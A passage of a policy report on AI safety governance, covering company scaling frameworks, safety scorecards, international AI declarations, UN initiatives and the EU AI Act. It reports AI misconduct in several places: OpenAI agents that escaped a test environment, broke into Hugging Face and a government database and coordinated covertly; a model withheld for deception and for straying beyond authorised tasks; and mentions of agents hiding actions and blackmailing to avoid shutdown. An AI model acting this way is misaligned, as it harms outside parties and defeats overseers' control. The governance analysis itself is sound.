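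Zhipu, now called Z.ai, promised in Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's panel found none in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, about sixteen months after the deadline, which makes this one of the clearest broken promises from Seoul. The panel also advised Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the original sixteen signatories.

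The panel attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to regulation in China and called complete reliance on government guidance "complete passivity". This criticism is a little harsh, since a company can rewrite its own policy but not a regulation. But regulation can replace a company's own policy only if it covers the same dangers. Chinese developers have had a domestic example to follow since July 2025, when Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a model framework. It sets "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" for early warnings.

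### How the promises changed

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The company had already loosened some details. In October 2024 it changed its threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its next security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard had to withstand.

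Anthropic explained the second change by saying that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. This explanation is reasonable in itself, but when a company lowers a standard just before having to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it did so for technical reasons or for convenience.

The largest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It separated what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declined to commit to following the second list on its own. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

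Some of Anthropic's promises in the new policy depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay as needed until it matches them. In other situations, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it is not obliged to.

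OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made similar reservations. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it relax requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own measures might depend on other developers adopting similar ones.

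Conditional promises can help competitors cooperate. If two companies each promise to hold back as long as the other does, both can stop without fear of losing. But each needs to know what the other is doing, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information. If each suspects the other of pressing ahead, both may continue even though both would prefer to stop.

The reservations are hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, which has no exception for competitors. Companies can cite the clause that lets their approaches evolve, but it covers how they meet the commitments, and an exception for competitors changes the commitments themselves.

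*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the rewrite by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow in practice, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. The rewrite added regular risk reports, and a revision in April let the trustees request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, however, Anthropic narrowed access to the full reports inside the company. It had promised to show them to all staff with regular clearance, but now has to show them to at least 200 employees, while the rest see a version with minimal redactions. The policy requires more public disclosure than it did before the rewrite but is less likely to force a halt.

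### How outsiders score the companies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in other safety-critical industries and covered how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks could score 52 percent.

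While that study graded what companies had written, the Summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute also graded what they did. Seven experts examined nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a company survey. They graded each company in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
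|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

No company got more than a D+ for "existential safety", which concerns preparation for the most extreme risks. The experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if models approached certain red lines.

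The grades reflect a demanding view of safety. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and its panel included Stuart Russell, who helped found the scientists' dialogues, and the president of Encode. The experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't recalculate the results. The small gap between Z.ai and Alibaba means little. But readers can check many of the underlying facts, such as whether a company has published a framework.

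Neither study is a full audit of whether companies kept their promises. In a log of its policy revisions, Anthropic (2026) gives a limited audit of its own first year under the policy. It reports that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. Its current policy calls for a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether its decisions were safe.

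### A threshold crossed

Anthropic's research threshold faced its first serious test in autumn 2026, when METR reviewed the company's August risk report with access to non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

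Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic based this claim on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, the company had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other a trend.

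Anthropic had reworded the threshold in July so that AI would not count as having crossed it if automation only offset a slowdown from other causes and progress stayed at its usual pace. The company wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it admitted it had found difficult to define. METR's doubts show why outside review matters for such a threshold, since the two groups examined much of the same evidence and disagreed about whether AI had already crossed it.

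Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, also reported a delay in training. Anthropic's policy has no automatic halt at the research threshold, so the company's leaders probably decided on the pause separately.

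A pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but the training delay addresses recursive self-improvement more directly. Neither is a general halt. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### The dispute with the Department of War

Anthropic had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. In early 2026 the department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance within the United States and on fully autonomous weapons. These limits on use were separate from the capability thresholds in its scaling policy.

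On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, although OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" standard that Anthropic had rejected.

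Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Neither ruling finally decided whether the government could punish a supplier in this way. The Future of Life Institute's July index still credited Anthropic with limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

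Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that a company will sometimes keep a limit even when it loses a lot by doing so. It is weaker evidence that the limit works, because a customer can go ahead with the use by turning to another supplier that interprets "autonomous weapon" more narrowly. The dispute also shows that a government can press a company to abandon a red line as well as to adopt one.

Two restrictions also leave many military uses open. The index's experts noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. They criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians.

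### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, confirmed that it had not met those standards. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September 2026, citing a Wall Street Journal account that the model was more deceptive and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

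The decision is evidence that internal tests can lead a company to stop a commercial release. It also shows that a company may act on dangers outside its main thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had no "high" or "critical" level for deception, although one of the Beijing scientists' red lines ruled out models that mislead their designers.

However, OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders could see that the company had withheld a model, but not how close other models had come to failing. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. This was appropriate if the company had fixed the problem, but the release alone doesn't show that it had.

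### Are company policies the beginning of shared rules?

Amodei argues that careful companies can start a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that the strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

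The spread of safety frameworks fits his account. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Eight months later, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by the end of 2025 researchers could compare twelve. Raman and colleagues found that the early frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind covered similar dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomy. Lawmakers then built on these frameworks. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to establish and disclose safety frameworks, Jackson and colleagues report, and the European Union's code of practice draws on the same approach.

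But competition could have spread the weaker promises too. Google DeepMind and OpenAI made some safeguards depend on what competitors do in 2025, and Anthropic followed in 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets the July index as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, companies quickly adopted the norm that a developer should publish a framework, but the norm that it should stop at a red line has not spread in the same way.

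The other objection is that companies write, measure and judge their own limits. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set itself the safety goal of building, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* declares the goal complete in October, based on the company's own comparison, using a test and pass mark it had chosen. The result may well be sound, and a published goal is easier to criticise than a private one.

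Self-set limits are also somewhat weaker when a company can fail to meet them without having to stop development. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains that the original policies were meant as "forcing functions". If a company could not train a more capable model until it had better security, the whole company would have a reason to improve security. Anthropic hopes that public goals will have a similar effect, but missing a goal does a company less harm than delaying a model.

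Defenders of company policies can fairly reply that the alternative in 2023 was no policy at all, and that the recent pauses show companies take the dangers seriously. But the pauses depended on a few executives, and a new chief executive or a shortage of money could change the decision. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

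Companies could make their limits more dependable by adopting them together, but antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree to. Some companies joined governments in the Paris Call in November 2026. Amodei now wants legislation that would require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators embedded inside companies, and limit the speed of AI self-improvement. Anthropic likewise concludes in its policy that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

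## What have governments agreed on without a treaty?

Governments have adopted a series of international texts on AI since 2019 that create no legal duties. The early ones are mostly lists of values, which almost any government could accept. The two main texts of 2026 ask for more specific things, such as independent testing and a means of shutting a model down, but neither the United States nor China signed them. (The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty and has a separate history.)

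### Principles and a code

The OECD adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in May 2019. The five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, be robust and safe, and have someone accountable for it. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely switch off a system that risks causing undue harm. Nearly fifty governments, including the United States, have adopted the principles. The G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a version of them in 2019. Each government decides for itself what following them involves.

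In November 2021, the 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural agency, went further. They adopted a recommendation that AI should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, and that people should make final decisions about life and death. These are prohibitions on particular uses of AI, and no other text with so many adopters comes as close to a red line. But the recommendation does not define mass surveillance, so a government can describe its street cameras as crime prevention. China adopted it and still runs one of the world's largest camera networks. The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

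The G7 addressed companies instead. In October 2023, as part of talks known as the Hiroshima process, it issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. In the code, the G7 asks them to test their systems before and after release, publish what the systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, protect models from theft and help users recognise AI-generated content. It also says in the principles that developers should not build or release systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety or human rights. This is not a red line, because the G7 did not explain how large a risk must be to count as "substantial".

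### Four summits

A series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to keep meeting.

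At Seoul in May 2024 governments came closest to promising red lines. In a ministerial statement, 27 countries and the European Union undertook to work out shared thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included models that help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. They meant to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign. (Sixteen companies made their own promise about thresholds at the same meeting.)

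The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. About sixty states and regional bodies, including China and India, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that dealt mostly with access, jobs and energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and said too little about national security.

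In New Delhi in February 2026, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Dozens of countries, including the United States and China, then endorsed a declaration that offered voluntary projects and set no limits. The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations are the only summit texts that both countries signed, and neither text required them to change any policy.

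CeSIA, the French group that helped organise the Global Call, was harsher. Its *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI", after the seven themes of the New Delhi summit) argues that voluntary principles are bound to be abandoned, bypassed or ignored. CeSIA wants a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which writes nuclear safety standards and sends inspectors, to set common red lines for AI and check that countries keep them. It accepts that data centres differ from reactors, but thinks some of the agency's methods would carry over.

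### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The agents, which are software that carries out tasks independently, had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also accessed a government database of health statistics.

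Earlier warnings about loss of control had relied mostly on laboratory experiments and forecasts. The July incidents gave diplomats an actual event to discuss, with an outside victim. In the General Assembly's annual debate that September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The incidents explain only part of that increase, since AI had also become far more widely used, but they help explain why so many of the year's proposals concern testing and incident reports.

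The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the General Assembly established in August 2025, chose the breach as the subject of its first short study. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), reports that three conditions had come together in a real system: a goal the developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. Researchers had long thought these conditions could lead to loss of control.

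The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better security would not necessarily contain an agent that understood the safeguards and planned around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control.

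Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected established ways of holding companies liable. They also find the panel's workings opaque. The first complaint is partly unfair, because the panel did blame poor security. But the disagreement matters for drafting red lines, because the remedy for a fault in the model is a limit on what developers may train. If the company was at fault, a duty to contain its tests might be enough, and courts already know how to enforce duties of that kind.

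On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that develop AI, and those in its supply chains, to agree on international red lines for the AI itself. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him suggesting that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". This is easier to apply than most official wording because investigators can establish whether an escape happened, but it identifies a dangerous model only after it has escaped. Türk also complained that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI, and he plans to approach their companies directly as well as working through governments.

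### The Call for Control

The *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* appeared on 21 September, the same day as the panel's study, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The text published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland makes three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
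- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

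The third demand is the most ambitious because it attaches a consequence to a threshold, though that consequence is a meeting rather than a halt. It also leaves the thresholds to be set later and asks governments only to "explore" creating the institution. The first demand is weak in a different way, because only governments can make testing mandatory and the signatories did not promise to do so. A signatory could therefore do nothing afterwards without breaking a commitment, even though it would be ignoring its own advice.

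Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty states signed, as did the president of the European Commission. The states are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

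The signatories therefore include none of the states that host the leading developers, which Finnemore and Sikkink would call critical states, though the Call remained open for other leaders to endorse. A few signatories have another kind of influence, such as the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Call did not mention chips.

### The Paris Call

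On 9 November President Macron brought together about fifty heads of government, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Unlike the September text, it was signed by companies as well as governments and contains commitments by the signatories themselves.

**Evaluation.** The signatories agreed to establish a common framework, with shared technical standards and tools, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. They also agreed to create a public repository for the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations, and to publish these findings in a standard format so that readers can compare them.

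**Responsibility.** Developers will comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. They will disclose what their models can do and the known risks, support independent evaluation where appropriate, and build mechanisms to shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. Governments accepted that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

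The signatories will share information about serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, and try to agree on how to classify them. Governments will offer confidential channels for employees to raise concerns without being punished.

The shutdown commitment is the most specific. It extends to training and internal use, which matters because a company can run a dangerous model for months without releasing it, and the July escape happened during a test. But a company that has a shutdown mechanism never has to use it, because the text sets no conditions for when a developer must stop.

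Other commitments contain escape clauses. Support for independent evaluation, for instance, has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. The reliance on national authorities is also a problem because Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI are American, and the US government, whose authorities would oversee them, did not sign.

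Published lists of the signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the same text under another title, names nine states and nine companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported six states and ten companies.

| | On both lists | Only on the Dutch list | Only in Stanciuc's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | Japan, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | None |
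| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | None | Sakana AI |

The Dutch list is more reliable because it comes from a signatory. The three extra states may have joined after an earlier list circulated. It is less clear why Sakana AI, a Japanese company, appears only in the news report.

Neither list includes the United States, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta had also not signed. Google and Meta had both accepted the Seoul commitments in 2024, so the Paris Call covers fewer of the largest developers than the Seoul text did. France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain signed the Paris Call after not signing the September call, but Germany, Australia, Singapore and a dozen others that signed in September are not on the Paris list.

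CeSIA criticized the Paris Call as weak because it sets no shared limits on risk. The text supports this, since it contains no prohibition and doesn't mention a threshold. The September call had at least raised the idea of states meeting when models crossed one. In the seven weeks between the two calls, the commitments became more practical, but the idea of a common limit disappeared. The companies' presence may have contributed, though the published text doesn't show who objected to what.

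The best defence of the Paris Call is that governments cannot agree on a limit until they measure risk in the same way. The ozone agreements followed this order. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to little beyond research and cooperation, and the Montreal Protocol added numerical limits two years later. But the Vienna Convention was a treaty, and the United States, home to the largest producer of CFCs, was a party to it.

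Two other efforts came out of the same week. Macron called for a ban on AI that endangers children, and a charter on the subject is due at the Paris Peace Forum, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, when it will hold the presidency, as Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments that matter most and that Paris failed to attract, so Britain would be negotiating with both.

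### The United Nations

The UN is the only forum where every state has a seat. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the scientific panel, which assesses evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, academics and campaigners. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the dialogue's subjects as safe development, the shortage of AI capacity in poorer countries, the compatibility of national rules, and AI's social and economic effects. The United States opposed the project at a Security Council debate the day before its launch.

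The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. Its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also repeats the International AI Safety Report's warning that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous. The resemblance is unsurprising, because Yoshua Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the panel. Maria Ressa, who announced the Global Call, joined him in introducing the panel's findings. But the panel's members come from all five UN regions, which gives governments outside the West and China more reason to trust its work.

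The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. About 1,500 delegates were expected, according to 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a Chinese news report. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the dialogue ended with an appeal for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of global governance. Participants asked to move from abstract ethics to practical measures, but the appeal contains none. The outcome was modest, though the General Assembly had set up the dialogue to hold discussions, not to negotiate rules. A second session will meet in New York in May 2027.

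#### The Security Council meeting

Unlike the dialogue, the Security Council can bind states. France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a high-level meeting on the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France raised the subject because AI spreads knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry that people can use for harm as well as good.

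Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members. All four wanted better incident reporting, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim in July, suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which record everything an agent did. He also warned against letting fear and science-fiction imagery drive decisions.

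Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Dario Amodei made the proposal closest to a red line. He wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would add little in law, since the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making the weapons by any means. It would probably be useful mainly as a basis for rules on testing models, which the convention does not cover.

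The governments were further apart. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese report of the meeting, summarise several of their positions:

| State | Position on 23 September |
|---|---|
| France | AI should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control its risks; states should write rules together under the UN |
| Britain | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and prepare for accidents |
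| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give equal weight to development and security |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls; talks should be between governments and by consensus |

Kratsios, speaking for the United States, also warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. The United States and Russia both resisted international control, though Russia did accept that people must control AI. Either country could veto a binding measure. The American executives had asked for more international cooperation than Kratsios seemed willing to accept.

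The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* suggests that the Council has some room to act without settling the dispute over who should govern AI. In an earlier statement, the Council stressed that uses of AI must comply with international law, including the laws of war and human rights law. Because the statement avoids that dispute, interested members can monitor AI's effects on security under existing law. This approach suits military uses better than loss of control, for which existing law provides little help.

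#### A framework within a year

At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

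The next day he told the Security Council that the framework should rest on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also reports his view that AI companies should be accountable like makers of aircraft and medicines. He named one clear prohibition, that people alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and again called for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, which are the subject of separate talks.

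Guterres's framework would manage risks and need not prohibit anything, so governments would have to commit to less than under Türk's red lines. His deadline still looks difficult to meet. A secretary-general can only propose a framework, and the United States rejects the whole idea. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and his successor will have to decide whether to pursue it.

### China's proposals and the demand for access

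China also favours the UN, but has proposed an organisation of its own. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang suggested a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, to share technology, train people and align national rules. The plan builds on President Xi's 2023 initiative, which held that every country has an equal right to develop AI and that AI should remain under human control. China returned to the subject at its annual AI conference, which issued the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (Xinhua, 2026) on 17 July. A chair's statement needs only the chair's approval, so it does not show that the countries present agreed.

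Many governments worry more about being left out of AI than about losing control of it, and the Chinese proposals appeal to them. In the UN consultation that Brookings described, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Critics suspect that, as well as sharing technology, China wants customers for its companies and influence over technical standards. The United States has similar commercial interests in the spread of its own models. The more important weakness for red lines is that an organisation built around sharing technology may be reluctant to restrict it.

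The demand for access is partly about money and computers. The Bridgetown summit called for more investment in AI in poorer countries, and participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said each country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

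It is also about who can judge whether AI is safe. At the Geneva dialogue, Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the scientific panel, said that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate models, audit their security and help write standards. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports his view that AI agents have widened this gap and that open-source models could help close it. A country without its own evaluators would have to trust American, Chinese or European testers to tell it whether anyone had crossed a red line. The September call's second demand responds to this concern. The Paris Call includes a weaker version of that demand, stating an intention to make evaluation methods and results more accessible to countries in different regions.

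The two aims can conflict. Open-source models let more people test AI, but users can also remove the safeguards, a risk that developers acknowledged in the Paris Call. Pooled computing power is less of a problem because the operator of a regional centre can see who is using it.

Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean remain poorly represented. Of the twenty states behind the September call, only Kenya and South Africa are African, and Sierra Leone is the only African state on the Paris list. Neither list includes any state from Latin America or the Caribbean, although the participants in Bridgetown urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. Guterres made a similar point to the Security Council, saying that most states have had little say in the technologies that will shape their futures.

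### How strong are the texts, and have they changed anything?

On Abbott and colleagues' three measures, the main texts rate roughly as follows:

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019) | Low | Low | Low; the OECD tracks national policies | China, though it endorsed the G20 version |
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | Low | Low, apart from two named uses | Low; members report on their own progress | United States |
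| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Low | Moderate | Low; the OECD publishes companies' reports | China |
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | Low | Low | Low | No leading AI power |
| Seoul ministerial statement (2024) | Low | Low | Low | China |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | Low | Low | Low | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | Low | Low | Low | Neither the United States nor China |
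| Call for Control (2026) | Low | Low | Low, unless states create the proposed institution | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India |
| Paris Call (2026) | Low | Moderate | Low; relies on national authorities | United States, China, Google, Meta |

All of these agreements are designed to impose little obligation. Precision has increased a little, mostly in texts that concern companies. Delegation has hardly changed in seven years, and no outside body can yet declare that a government or company has broken any of these promises.

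Weak texts can still affect conduct, and some of the most direct evidence comes from the Hiroshima process. In February 2025 the OECD introduced a questionnaire in which organisations explain how they apply the G7 code. Twenty completed it in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their answers appear in a common format, so they are easier to compare. But participation is voluntary, the OECD does not verify the answers, and a company can simply describe what it was already doing. The exercise shows that governments can persuade some companies to disclose more, but it provides little evidence about whether any of them became safer.

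The summits had more lasting results. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and Britain, the United States, Japan and others set up public institutes to test AI models. The Paris Call relies on the network that links these institutes. The Bletchley declaration probably deserves only part of the credit, since Britain had announced its institute before anyone signed. The Seoul summit led most of the sixteen companies to publish safety frameworks, though some later weakened their promises. Governments also promised in Seoul to develop shared thresholds, but that promise had no comparable result.

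Non-binding texts have also supplied wording for binding ones. The EU AI Act, for example, bases its definition of an AI system on the OECD's. These texts have influenced the terminology of binding rules more than the limits those rules place on AI.

It is too early to judge the texts of 2026. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a week after the September call, and Anthropic paused its releases three weeks after the Paris one, but each company cited its own safety concerns, and neither text required a halt. Outsiders can at least check some of the Paris commitments. If the standard format and the public repository exist by the end of 2027, and the repository contains findings that embarrass a signatory, the Paris Call will have changed what companies disclose.

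## How do laws and technical standards make a norm binding?

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives regulators and courts the authority to declare that a company has broken the rules, which nobody had under governments' voluntary texts on AI. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the Act also covers foreign companies if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use their systems' output.

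### What the EU prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act lists the AI practices it prohibits. Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025. In July 2026 the EU added two more, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which took effect on 2 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

| Prohibited practice | Main conditions and exceptions |
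|---|---|
| Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | Same condition |
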